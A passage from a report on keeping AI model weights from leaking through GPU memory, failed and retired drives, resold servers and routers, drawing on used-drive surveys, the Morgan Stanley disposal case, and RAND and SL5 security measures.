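| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, according to Google | Software update in December 2023 |
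| Nvidia and Arm | Not affected, according to the manufacturers | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in two devices; Intel did not respond | None announced |

AMD's fix for GPU memory leaks works only if an administrator installs the update and turns on a protective mode, which is off by default. The mode stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears data between them. AMD expects it to slow GPUs that several programs share. AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last updated in July 2025, lists the affected data-center products, including the Instinct MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X. The fix described in AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which covers a related leak from the GPU's registers, is also off by default.

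LeftoverLocals was a greater danger to users' conversations than to secret weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf reconstructed answers from an open-weight model whose weights they already had, and considered its last layer's weights too large to steal in full through the leak. They thought cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in a way that exposed their data, but couldn't confirm this because providers publish little about their systems.

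A leak from global memory, the GPU's main memory, would be more serious because the weights are stored there. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, describes one that let a malicious program read values left by another program on the same GPU. AMD fixed it in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD lists the Instinct MI100 to MI300X as unaffected, so the flaw mainly affected graphics cards and ordinary processors with built-in graphics. A researcher's workstation might contain one of those cards. Earlier academic work had found leaks between programs on Nvidia GPUs, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that those findings may be why Nvidia's newer products resisted LeftoverLocals.

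All these leaks require the attacker to run a program on a powered GPU, so they don't let someone who buys an unplugged GPU read the previous owner's weights. An accelerator's main memory is also a form of DRAM, so it should lose its contents soon after the power goes off, although the published tests of power loss used ordinary memory modules. The board has some flash for firmware, but normally far too little to hold a large model.

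A rented server can pass from one customer to the next without losing power. A restart may clear its main memory but leave old data on the GPUs unless the provider's software clears them too. The provider can avoid relying on that software by cutting power to the whole machine between customers.

### Why a failed drive is harder to return safely

When a drive fails under warranty, the manufacturer often sends a replacement first and charges the customer if the old drive doesn't come back by a deadline. The manufacturer may examine the returned drive, repair it and send it to another customer.

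A dead drive can't carry out an erase command, and a partly working one may reject it. Some solid-state drives become read-only when their flash wears out. Unless a failed drive is encrypted with a key stored elsewhere, its owner should assume that all the data on it can still be read after it leaves.

Published failure rates give a rough idea of how often this happens. The cloud storage company Backblaze reported that 1.36% of its hard disks failed in 2025, based on 344,196 drives. The next table applies this and other rates to a fleet of 10,000 drives, which could be in 1,000 servers with eight data drives and two boot drives each.

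| Type of drive | Annual failure rate | Failures a year among 10,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| All Backblaze hard disks, 2025 | 1.36% | 136 |
| All Backblaze hard disks, first quarter of 2026 | 1.24% | 124 |
| Young Backblaze hard disks above 20 TB, first quarter of 2026 | 0.85% | 85 |
| An aging 8 TB model, last quarter of 2025 | 10.29% | 1,029 |
| Backblaze solid-state drives, mid-2023 | 1.05% | 105 |

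The 2026 rates come from Backblaze (2026), and the rate for solid-state drives comes from Wccftech's *Backblaze Release Mid-Year SSD Report*. The solid-state rate is the closest match for the drives inside AI servers, but it is more than three years old. Backblaze also used its solid-state drives mainly to boot storage servers, which is lighter work than saving checkpoints. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 100 to 140 failures a year, with many more if the fleet includes a faulty or aging drive model.

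Some drives recorded as failed still work. One Toshiba model had an annualized failure rate of 16.95% in the third quarter of 2025, which Backblaze linked to routine firmware work with the manufacturer. Outliers that quarter led Backblaze (2025) to reexamine what counts as a drive failure. A drive removed for such work may still be able to erase itself, so fewer drives lack that ability than the failure rate suggests.

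Even a careful process will make mistakes at this volume. Suppose staff handle 99% of failed drives correctly and return the other 1% with readable data. With 136 failures a year, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁶, or about 75%. Over five years, they would make about seven. If the drives come from inference servers, a single mistake could expose a complete model.

### Keeping and destroying failed drives

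A drive-retention contract lets the customer keep a failed drive and still receive a replacement. Dell sells this as Keep Your Hard Drive, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sells it as Defective Media Retention. HPE also offers a broader version that covers other parts that can retain data. The broader version suits AI servers better because the customer may also need to keep a storage card with backup flash or a motherboard with a security chip.

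Customers normally buy retention with the server or its support plan, so a developer should decide before the first drive fails whether to buy it. A developer without it can still keep a failed drive by paying for the replacement. At an assumed price of $2,000 per drive, replacing 136 drives a year would cost $272,000, or about 0.35% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

The contract lets the customer keep the drive, but someone still has to destroy it. A developer can buy a machine or pay a contractor to bring one to the site. A disintegrator that meets the NSA's minimum speed of 100 solid-state drives an hour could destroy a year's failed drives in less than an hour and a half. The wait between sessions is a greater problem than the destruction. If a contractor comes once a month, about 11 failed drives will accumulate between visits. They need a locked container, a list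 of serial numbers and a count before destruction.

Technicians who have to decide which failed drives once held weights will sometimes get it wrong, especially with boot drives. A developer can spare them that decision by never returning any drive from a server that has loaded weights. If the whole server goes back for repair, staff first remove the data drives, the boot drives and any storage card that has backup flash.

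### Leased and resold equipment

A leasing company usually expects its servers back complete and working, so a developer that shreds the drives may owe their value. The developer can avoid a dispute by buying the drives and leasing only the rest of the server, or by agreeing in the lease on a price for drives it destroys. It should settle this before the servers arrive, because the leasing company has less reason to agree once the weights are on its drives.

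A lease can also end unexpectedly if the developer or hosting company goes bankrupt. Creditors may take the servers before anyone has erased them, and the staff who knew what each server held may have left. Encrypting the drives and keeping the keys on a separate server helps, as long as the creditors don't get that server too.

Planned replacement removes far more drives than failure does. Early in 2025, Amazon told investors that it had cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, but that January Meta raised its estimate for certain servers to five and a half years. These are accounting estimates, but they suggest how many drives are retired. A company that replaces a fleet of 10,000 drives every five years retires 2,000 a year on average, or about 1,667 if it keeps them for six. Most of these drives still work and can carry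 out an erase command, so they are easier to sanitize than the 136 that fail.

Used server drives reach ordinary buyers, and someone can collect them in large numbers without breaking into a data center. The hardware site ServeTheHome acquired 1,347 of them between 2016 and 2024, as described in *We Bought 1347 Used Data Center SSDs to Look at SSD Endurance*. The site wanted to know how heavily the previous owners had used the drives, so its figures don't show how many still held data.

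An accelerator is much safer to resell than a drive. If the seller removes the board from the server and leaves it without power for an hour, its memory should no longer contain any weights. The buyer may face a different risk, since a previous owner could have altered the firmware. But sellers also offer AI hardware as complete servers, because the GPUs need a matching chassis, power supply and cooling. Even if the buyer wants only the GPUs, the server will come with its boot drives, data drives and security chip unless the seller removes them.

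## What studies of second-hand drives and failed disposals show

Unlike ServeTheHome, other buyers have searched used drives for the previous owners' data, and most of their surveys found such data on more than half of the readable drives. These surveys mainly covered ordinary computers and USB drives. The best evidence about large companies comes from a 2023 study of used routers and from official investigations of Morgan Stanley, a US bank that lost track of most of a group of about 1,000 hard drives.

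### Surveys of used drives

In August 1998 Simson Garfinkel bought ten used computers. The first had been a law firm's file server and still held client documents, he recalled in *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2004), a talk on used drives. Others held a database of mental health patients and a novelist's draft manuscript.

Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later bought 158 used drives from eBay and other sellers for less than $1,000. Of these, 129 worked, and the previous owners had properly sanitized only 12, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*. On 28 drives, the owners had made little or no attempt to erase anything. One of these had apparently come from a cash machine in Illinois and contained a year of transactions. Owners had formatted about 60% of the disks, but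 formatting in Windows at that time left the data in place. One formatted disk held more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

Andrew Jones, a researcher at the British telecoms company BT, led a series of yearly surveys with several universities from 2005. The first covered 92 disks from the UK. The fourth, reported in *The 2008 Analysis of Information Remaining on Disks Offered for Sale* (Jones, Dardick and colleagues, 2009), examined 338 disks from five countries. Buyers bought the disks in small batches at auctions, at computer fairs and on eBay, so that no single seller's habits would dominate the results. The researchers searched copies of the disks with tools similar to free software, without knowing where each disk had come from. BT and Sims Lifecycle Services, a company that disposes of computer equipment, paid for the survey. A disposal company benefits from alarming results, but the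 paper gives its counts for each country, so readers can check the totals.

*The 2016 Analysis of Information Remaining on Computer Hard Disks* (Martin, Jones and Alzaabi, 2016) used the same method on 40 disks from shops in the United Arab Emirates. One disk held an oil and gas company's geological data, a map of where undiscovered oil was most likely, and forecasts up to 2034. On another, the owner had encrypted some bank statements with a password based on a date of birth that appeared in other files on the disk.

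Later surveys covered flash storage. In 2019 the University of Hertfordshire examined 200 used USB drives, half from the US and half from the UK. Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, commissioned the study (WeLiveSecurity, 2019). TechRepublic reported that 68% of the US drives and 67% of the UK drives still contained data. Comparitech says the university's earlier study of used memory cards found personal data on 65% of them. Researchers at Abertay University in Scotland bought 100 USB drives on eBay and found retrievable files on 68 (Toulas, 2021, *Researchers Say 68% of the USB Sticks Resold on eBay*).

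The table gives each result as a share of the readable drives. Where a survey reported only percentages, the counts are approximate.

| Survey | Media | Bought | Readable | Properly wiped | Data recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2003 | Hard disks, US | 158 | 129 | 12 (9%) | Up to 117 (91%) |
| First Jones survey, 2005 | Hard disks, UK | 92 | About 80 | About 13 (16%) | About 67 (84%) |
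| Jones and colleagues, 2008 disks; a disposal company helped pay | Hard disks, five countries | 338 | 219 | 61 (28%) | 158 (72%) |
| Martin and colleagues, 2016 | Hard disks, UAE | 40 | 33 | 7 (21%) | 26 (79%) |
| University of Hertfordshire, 2019; Comparitech commissioned it | USB drives, US and UK | 200 | Up to 194 | Up to 59 (30%) | 135 (70%) |
| Abertay University, 2021 | USB drives, eBay | 100 | 100 | 32 (32%) | 68 (68%) |

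Secure Data Recovery, which sells data recovery services, also tested hard disks whose sellers claimed to have sanitized them. *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* reports that only 30.7% were properly sanitized, and that the company's engineers recovered more than six million files from 42 disks. The 30.7% figure is close to the others, but the company has a commercial interest in showing how much it can recover.

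### Why the percentages can't be averaged

The simple average of the six wiped shares in the table is about 23%, but it gives the 33 readable disks from the Emirates as much weight as the 219 in the 2008 survey, so it doesn't describe any real group of drives.

The 2008 paper appears to contain an error of this kind. It gives the share of wiped disks as 36% in its conclusion and as 33% to 36% elsewhere, but its own counts work out to 28%. The unweighted average of the five countries' percentages is 33%, because it counts Germany's 17 readable disks, more than half of them wiped, as much as Britain's 87. Sellers in North America had wiped only 3 of 56 disks.

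Pooling the drives from all the surveys wouldn't solve the problem either, because the surveys covered different media and decades and defined failure differently. A disk with one leftover web page and a disk with a company's whole customer database may both count as having recoverable data.

Surveys also differ in how many drives the researchers had to leave out. In 2008, 119 of the 338 disks were damaged or didn't work. Jones and colleagues thought many of these probably still held all the data they had when they failed. The share of all the disks bought that held data was therefore between 47%, if none of the unreadable disks did, and 82%, if all of them did. The failed drives that the researchers left out may be the most relevant to an AI developer.

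The share of wiped drives seems to rise over time, from 9% in 2003 to about 30% in the latest two surveys in the table, but those two covered USB drives, while the early surveys covered hard disks. The yearly surveys led by Jones are better evidence of a trend because they used one method throughout. In them, the wiped share rose sharply between 2005 and 2006 and then leveled off. Jones and colleagues also found in 2008 that more people were relying on ineffective methods such as formatting.

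### What the surveys show about an AI developer

The surveys are good evidence that many people who sell a drive don't know how to erase it. They are much weaker evidence of how often a company with trained staff makes the same mistake, because most of the drives came from ordinary computers. The buyers bought drives singly or in small lots to avoid depending on one seller. This probably skewed the samples further toward ordinary computers, because data centers usually dispose of their drives by the pallet.

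The surveys also can't count the drives that owners destroyed. Suppose a company retires 1,000 drives, shreds 950 and sells 50, of which 15 still hold data. A researcher who bought all 50 would report that 30% contained data, although the company sold only 1.5% of its retired drives with data still on them. Even that rate could be serious if one of the 15 drives held a complete model.

Encryption could cause a survey to overcount wiped disks. Martin and colleagues counted a disk as clean if it contained only zeros or only random data. Encrypted data also looks random, so they may have counted an encrypted disk as clean even though its owner had erased nothing. If the key still existed, the data could be recovered. The effect is probably small in their survey because it found only seven clean disks, but it could be larger in a survey of current laptops or servers, which more often use encryption.

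A few of the disks in the 2008 survey did come from company servers. In Australia the researchers bought a complete set of disks from a chemical supplier's server, which held the supplier's catalog, ordering system and website. Some of the files were less than three weeks old. A second server had belonged to a pension board. Its seller had said it couldn't start, but it started normally, and its disks contained administrator passwords. Three more disks, sold as a set, came from a company that provided IT support to banks. Someone had formatted them, but the researchers still found diagrams of the company's network and procedures for connecting remotely to the banks' networks.

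These cases are too few to estimate how often disposal fails, but they show that disks from the same server may be sold together. One buyer could therefore receive every piece of a model stored across those disks.

An older Computerwoche article, *Idaho utility hard drives, with data, turn up on eBay*, reported that drives from the electricity company Idaho Power had appeared on eBay with data still on them. It also cited audits by one firm, which found readable data on 25% to 30% of the drives that its clients believed they had erased. Those clients may have had particular reasons to ask for an audit, so the rate may not apply to other companies. Garfinkel told Computerwoche that the share of used drives with usable data was falling.

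### Used corporate routers

The security company ESET found better evidence on business equipment by accident. Its researchers had bought used routers, which direct traffic between networks, to build a test laboratory. The first still held the settings of its previous owner, a well-known Silicon Valley software company. The team then bought more, for a total of 18 (Camp, 2023, *How I (could’ve) stolen your corporate secrets for $100*). Such routers typically cost $50 to $150 each.

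One router didn't work, and two were copies of each other, which left 16 separate networks. The researchers used only the manufacturers' own commands and tools, and never opened a case or tried to recover deleted data. Nine of the 16 (56%) still had their complete settings. The previous owners had wiped five properly and protected two so well that they revealed little more than network addresses.

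| What the settings contained | Networks, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Enough to identify the previous owner | 9 |
| Passwords or keys for remote access, or scrambled administrator passwords | 9 |
| Keys that routers use to recognize each other | 8 |
| Connection details for specific applications | 8 |
| Credentials for joining other networks as a trusted party | 4 |
| Data that allowed other companies to connect | 3 |
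| Information about customers | 2 |

The sample covered only sixteen networks, so even if it was random, the true share of used corporate routers with complete settings could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. But the owners included a law firm, a data-center company and two organizations with more than 10,000 employees, so the failures weren't limited to small firms with no IT staff.

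A router's storage is far too small for a large model, but its settings might help someone reach the servers where the weights are stored. WeLiveSecurity (2023) cites research that put the average price of stolen access to a company's network at about $2,800, far more than the price of a used router. An AI developer that destroys every drive but sells its old routers could still give away useful information about its network. The danger is smaller if the developer changes the passwords and keys whenever it retires a router.

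Some of the previous owners told ESET they had given their routers to companies for secure destruction or wiping. Others ignored repeated warnings. Several routers had come from firms that manage networks for other companies, and two of those firms had hundreds of clients between them. A client might never have known that a router holding its information existed, and so would have had no reason to ask how its supplier disposed of it.

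### How Morgan Stanley's drives reached an auction site

The fullest public account of a failed disposal is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US brokers. It concerns Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business, which settled without admitting or denying the findings.

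Morgan Stanley planned to close two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. In 2014 it signed a contract with a moving and storage company that had no experience destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist, which the SEC calls IT Corp A, would wipe or degauss the devices and resell them. Morgan Stanley would receive 60% to 70% of the proceeds, along with inventories and certificates of destruction. But Morgan Stanley never reviewed IT Corp A or approved it as a subcontractor.

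IT Corp A recorded each device it handled in a database that Morgan Stanley could read, and wiped the devices it resold. Early in the project, the moving company stopped using IT Corp A and began selling hard drives to another firm, IT Corp B, without telling Morgan Stanley. IT Corp B could have destroyed the data, but nobody asked it to, and it resold the drives believing they were already blank.

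The moving company still charged for wiping, and Morgan Stanley paid. The moving company also forwarded "Certificates of Indemnification" from IT Corp B, which it called certificates of destruction. The certificates recorded only that IT Corp B had taken possession of the devices and the risk of losing them. They carried IT Corp B's name and logo, so anyone at Morgan Stanley who read them would have seen that a company they didn't know had the drives.

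Morgan Stanley had other chances to notice. IT Corp A had stopped updating its database and issuing certificates, and Morgan Stanley apparently never asked for or received its share of the resale money. In March 2017, Morgan Stanley learned of problems with the moving company's records. Two months later, it lowered the moving company's risk rating from "Moderate" to "Low" in its annual review.

On October 25, 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley. He had bought hard drives on an online auction site and could read the bank's data on them. He advised the bank to get "some kind of verification of data destruction" from its vendors. Morgan Stanley bought the drives back from him and began an investigation.

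The moving company had sold about 4,900 pieces of equipment. Many had no storage, but they included 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. An array divides each file among its drives, so someone needs most of the drives, in the right order, to read it. Morgan Stanley's policy therefore advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The drives traveled to IT Corp B's warehouse still in their cabinets, and IT Corp B sold shelves with the drives in place.

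Each array had about 19 drives. Nineteen current 7.68 TB drives would hold about 146 TB, enough for ten full checkpoints of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. If the drives stayed in order, the buyer would also have the arrangement needed to read the files.

In June 2021 Morgan Stanley obtained another 14 drives from a later buyer, 13 of which together contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives from the project were still missing when the SEC issued its order in 2022.

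### Gaps in the chain of custody

The investigation also found problems in other disposals. In several, the media may have been destroyed properly, but Morgan Stanley couldn't prove it.

| Media | Number | What probably happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup tapes from one of the two data centers | 8,000 | A subcontractor burned them in 2016 | One email, sent about 18 months later |
| Backup tapes from New York and New Jersey, 2015 | 32,000 | IT Corp A shredded them | Certificates that didn't state the method |
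| Equipment from a New York City data center, 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | No certificates |
| Servers in Weehawken, New Jersey, 2017 | 61 servers with 244 drives | The contractor destroyed them | Certificates whose serial numbers at first didn't match |
| Storage devices from local branches | 42 missing | Unknown | No record of where they went |

Morgan Stanley's rules required a contractor to destroy tapes within 24 hours of receiving them, and Morgan Stanley to check a random sample. None of the 40,000 tapes was handled according to these rules. For the 8,000 tapes, IT Corp B said in its email that another company had burned them, but also that Morgan Stanley's lot number was not the one IT Corp B had used. A developer in the same position couldn't tell whether its old checkpoints had been destroyed.

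The Weehawken servers show how an inventory can fail even if nobody loses a drive. The first certificate listed only the 61 servers, so Morgan Stanley asked for one that listed all 244 drives. The serial numbers on the second certificate didn't match Morgan Stanley's records because each drive carried more than one, and the two companies had written down different ones. By then the contractor had destroyed the drives, so nobody could recheck the labels. Morgan Stanley eventually confirmed the match with information from the manufacturers. A developer can avoid this by telling everyone which number to record, or by scanning the same label at every step.

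### Encryption that came too late

The 42 missing branch devices kept fragments of recently used documents so that staff didn't have to fetch them from a data center each time. Inference servers often keep local copies of weights for the same reason. The branch devices could encrypt their contents, but Morgan Stanley didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software left older data unencrypted and readable unless it was overwritten.

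Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of these devices in 2019. In February 2020 it discovered the encryption flaw and realized that four devices were missing. In 2021 it did a full inventory, which included devices retired before 2019, and found that another 38 were missing.

An asset register from 2019 could have correctly listed encryption as "on" for all 500 devices even though some of their files were still unencrypted. A developer should therefore record both whether encryption is on and when it began, and compare that date with when the device first held weights. It also needs to confirm that the software encrypted existing files, although even then a solid-state drive may keep the old, readable versions.

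### The penalties

In July 2020, Morgan Stanley notified about 15 million customers that devices from the data centers might still contain their information. In October, two of its banks agreed to pay $60 million under the *Consent Order* (2020) issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks. The OCC found that the banks had failed to assess the risk of using subcontractors, monitor the vendor, and keep a proper inventory of the customer data on the devices. It found similar failures in the 2019 disposals.

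The SEC fined Morgan Stanley a further $35 million in September 2022. Six states settled with the company for another $6.5 million in November 2023, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $6.5 Million Settlement with Morgan Stanley* (2023). With the earlier penalty, these total $101.5 million. The states concluded that adequate vendor controls and hardware inventories could have prevented both incidents, according to VermontBiz's *Clark and Gaffney announce $595,000 settlement with Morgan Stanley over data security* (2023).

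That conclusion seems right for the hard drives from the data centers. If Morgan Stanley had compared a list of the drives it sent away with the certificates it received, it would have noticed within weeks that certificates were missing, without any special knowledge of data recovery or storage technology. The case of the branch devices is less simple, because an inventory would have revealed the missing ones sooner, but the old files on them would still have been unencrypted.

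### Why a loss of weights might go unnoticed

Neither RAND's examples of discarded drives nor the published accounts of these surveys and disposals mention AI model weights. The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring, because the loss of weights on a discarded drive would be hard to detect.

In a 2004 talk, Garfinkel offered three possible reasons why people seldom hear about data being found on used drives. Owners may clear most drives properly, such discoveries may be too common to make the news, or few buyers may notice what is on the drives. The surveys are strong evidence that most owners don't clear drives properly, at least for drives that reach ordinary buyers. For model weights, the most likely of the three reasons is that few buyers would notice them.

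A weight file is harder for a buyer to recognize than a bank statement or a passport, because it consists mostly of numbers and its name may mean nothing to someone outside the company. Many buyers would format the drive and use it. Even researchers might miss the file. In their privacy study, Martin and colleagues looked mainly for office documents, images, PDFs and web pages, and for anything that identified a person or an organization. A drive full of weights might contain none of these. Most of the surveys also date from before large language models were valuable enough to steal.

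The developer is unlikely to notice when a stranger reads a discarded drive, because nobody logs in to its systems and there is no unusual activity to investigate. If the disposal records are wrong, the developer may also believe that the drive no longer exists. Morgan Stanley learned about its hard drives only because a buyer looked at the data, recognized the owner and wrote to the bank. The SEC's order describes the recovery of only the consultant's drives and the 14 that turned up in 2021, out of about 1,000.

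Suppose, for illustration, that one buyer in 50 would examine a drive, recognize the weights and tell the developer. If the developer lost ten such drives to ten different buyers, there would be about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of them would tell the developer. A buyer who understood what the file was worth might also have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Stolen weights may also cause no visible harm for a long time. A stolen model running on private servers is unlikely to prompt the kind of customer complaints that can lead investigators to the source of stolen bank details. If the model later appeared in public, the developer might recognize it from its answers, but would still have to work out whether the copy came from a drive, an employee or a network attack.

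Even a developer that discovered the loss might not announce it. The SEC's case against Morgan Stanley relied on rules that protect customers' records, and the firm had millions of customers to notify. A drive that held only model weights would contain no customer records, so those rules wouldn't require the developer to tell anyone.

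## What AI developers publish and which practices close the path

A leak through a discarded drive might go unnoticed, so outsiders have to judge a developer's disposal practices by its rules and the evidence that it follows them. Several organizations have written security measures for AI systems, but most of these measures protect machines in use, and only a few cover retired storage media.

### RAND's measures for model weights

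RAND's 2024 lists of measures for its five security levels contain no explicit rule on wiping or destroying drives, even though the report warns about discarded storage. The only explicit disposal rule, at SL2, is that staff shred work-related printed material. Shredding protects passwords and design documents but does little to protect model weights, which hardly anyone would print. At one character per weight and 3,000 characters per page, the hypothetical trillion-parameter model would fill more than 300 million pages.

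The lists do include measures that limit what someone could read from a retired drive.

| Level | Measure | Effect on retired drives |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Use at least 128-bit encryption for weights, on a best-effort basis | Protects the encrypted copies if the key isn't on the drive |
| SL2 | Use at least 256-bit encryption and keep all keys in a key management system | A drive is less likely to take a usable key with it |
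| SL2 | Keep weights on servers only, and prevent or search for copies that break the rules | Fewer laptops and workstations hold weights |
| SL3 | Store weights in a few central places, on dedicated devices | Staff know which drives need strict disposal |
| SL3 | Follow NIST's SP 800-171 | Staff must sanitize retired media |
| SL4 | Match the controls of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services | Staff must also track, document and verify disposal |
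| SL5 | Isolate the weights' network completely, and allow no way to recover a lost key | Few devices can leave, and a destroyed key stays destroyed |

The SL2 measures apply to every copy, so in principle no drive should contain readable weights. But a developer can enforce this only on copies it finds. A network search can find a file on a running server, but not a deleted file or one on a drive in a storeroom. Staff therefore have to search before a technician removes the drive, and even if they find nothing, the drive may still hold recoverable data from weights that were deleted earlier.

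At SL3, employees can no longer copy the full weights unless several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. RAND would let only 20 people make copies, and the developer records each copy. Those records are a good start for a register of drives, but one approved copy on a storage cluster may span a thousand drives, and the storage software may later move it to others.

SL3 is also the first level to require sanitizing retired media, through SP 800-171. That seems late, because someone who buys a used drive needs little skill. The lists are only estimated minimums, so the gap doesn't mean a developer at a lower level can skip sanitization.

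Limits on network output, one of the main defenses at SL4, don't restrict data that leaves on a drive. RAND gives an example limit of 5% of the weights' size per year. For the hypothetical model's 2 TB of 16-bit weights, that is 100 GB a year. A single drive holding a complete copy would contain as much data as the limit allows over the network in 20 years.

SL5 has the closest thing to a rule on drives. Several people must review and approve anything that takes information out of the isolated network, including hard drives. Staff must encrypt the information and put it on easily destroyed devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, which is 20 GB for the 2 TB model. A 7.68 TB server drive has 384 times that capacity, so it couldn't leave with information on it. RAND suggests optical discs instead.

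RAND does not explain what to do with a server drive that fails inside the isolated network. The size limit suggests destroying it there and letting only the debris out. SL5 also calls for the same level of protection as top secret intelligence, so the NSA's destruction rules would apply.

The weights may leave the isolated network only inside a proposed tamperproof module, which would run the model but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no such product in 2024 but expected developers to use one wherever a model serves users, including at customers' own sites. Each module would contain a complete model, so someone would have to track it through repair and retirement as carefully as a storage drive.

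### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, government security specialists and data-center operators, has begun to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of these requirements, version 0.1.

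The draft has 43 controls in ten of the control families in NIST's SP 800-53, such as access control and personnel security. It has none from the media protection family, which includes NIST's main rule on sanitizing media, and it omits NIST's control on disposing of components. NIST's text for one control on tampering includes disposal in a system's life cycle, but the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add mentions only design, manufacturing and integration.

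Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips, so these omissions don't mean that the task force considers disposal unimportant. They write that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP High. A developer that used only the current draft would have no rule for retired drives.

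Developers also need to arrange some disposal measures before they acquire the hardware. They can't add a Sanitize command or an external access key to a drive that was built without one, and they have to agree on lease terms before the servers arrive. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to write security features into their purchase contracts for AI accelerators, and could extend this to drives in a future version of their work.

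#### Carrying weights between sites

The draft would also create more media to retire. It puts every system that directly uses the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Each enclave is in a single building, and no network may link two enclaves directly, so staff have to carry any transfer above the limit on encrypted physical media.

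Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites that train a model together and synchronize their work daily by physical media. If each delivery contained the invented model's full 16-bit weights, one delivery a day in one direction would put 365 complete copies in transit each year. If staff rotated ten drives, each would make about 36 trips a year and might keep parts of earlier versions in its hidden space.

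Encryption protects these copies as long as the key travels separately. But the rule adds portable drives holding complete models to a design that otherwise keeps the weights in one building, and the draft doesn't cover how to retire those drives. The task force is still asking whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link well enough against a state. If that is possible, developers might not need to carry drives.

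#### Controls that would also help with disposal

A few controls in the draft are mainly for other purposes but would also make disposal safer. At least two authorized people must be present at all times in the rooms that house the network, and a vendor's technician must be escorted continuously. A contractor must also pass its security obligations on to its subcontractors. Every disposal contract should include such a clause, because Morgan Stanley's drives went missing after a moving company changed subcontractors without telling the bank.

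### Guidance that covers disposal

RAND's 2026 report does have explicit disposal rules, but only for the techniques behind AI models. At the second of its five levels for techniques (ISL2), staff sanitize or destroy any device or paper document that might contain them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the measures at the two lowest levels a minimal burden, so the burden is a weak reason to omit them.

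At ISL3, staff sanitize decommissioned storage according to NIST's 2025 guidelines or by an equivalent method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count multipass overwriting as equivalent, but developers should use the Sanitize command on solid-state drives instead.

These rules arguably cover weights too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A drive that holds weights might therefore expose those techniques as well.

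The 2026 report also covers copies that a developer could easily overlook. An operating system that runs short of memory may swap, meaning it writes part of the memory's contents to a drive. Hibernation saves the memory's contents to a drive before the machine powers off. On a server that has decrypted the weights, either process could leave readable weights or keys on the boot drive. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would turn off hibernation and encrypt swap files. At ISL4, they would stop swapping on systems with direct access to the techniques.

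ISL4 also has temporary copies expire automatically, for example at the end of a project. This helps with copies that researchers forget to delete, as long as expiry makes the data unreadable and doesn't just remove the file from the file list.

Two other ISL4 measures would make disposal more work. One is to replace hardware in the most sensitive environments at short, fixed intervals, before weaknesses accumulate. Replacing 10,000 drives every three years means disposing of about 3,333 a year, compared with 2,000 on a five-year cycle. The other is to keep important security logs on media that nobody can overwrite or erase, which the owner eventually has to destroy.

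At ISL5, two people handle every physical transfer of data between separated areas, and staff check the media and their contents before and after. A developer could use the same procedure when it sends a drive to the shredder, checking serial numbers instead of contents.

#### Government guidance

In its guide to cybersecurity risks in AI systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) tells staff who dispose of an AI system to account for the model's weights, data, test results, containers and web applications, as well as the underlying equipment. This is more helpful than a general instruction to wipe the drives, because engineers sometimes leave weights in a container without realizing it. The guide covers systems that the department or its contractors operate, so it applies to an AI company only for its work as a contractor.

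For data in the cloud, DoD treats destroying the encryption keys as destroying the data. It also tells staff to follow the NSA's manual, which requires physically destroying most storage devices, but it doesn't explain how the two rules fit together. The most sensible reading is that staff destroy the keys when they give up cloud storage, and the provider destroys the drives when it retires them. A contract should require the provider to destroy the drives, because the customer can't.

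*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and partner agencies, covers the data that developers use to train and operate AI systems. Its recommendations include secure deletion, according to Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards*. Training data and checkpoints may share a storage cluster, in which case properly sanitizing the cluster's drives protects both.

### What developers' statements can establish

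RAND's two reports contain indirect evidence of what AI companies do. The experts interviewed for the 2024 report included eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies. Many of the experts understood that organizations had already adopted many of the report's measures, especially those at the lower levels. In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already be following the lower-level measures, which include the ISL2 disposal rule. Neither report names a company that follows these measures or describes a check of any company's disposal records.

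Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document. The contributions show that people at these companies have thought about protecting weights from states, but not that the companies follow the draft standard.

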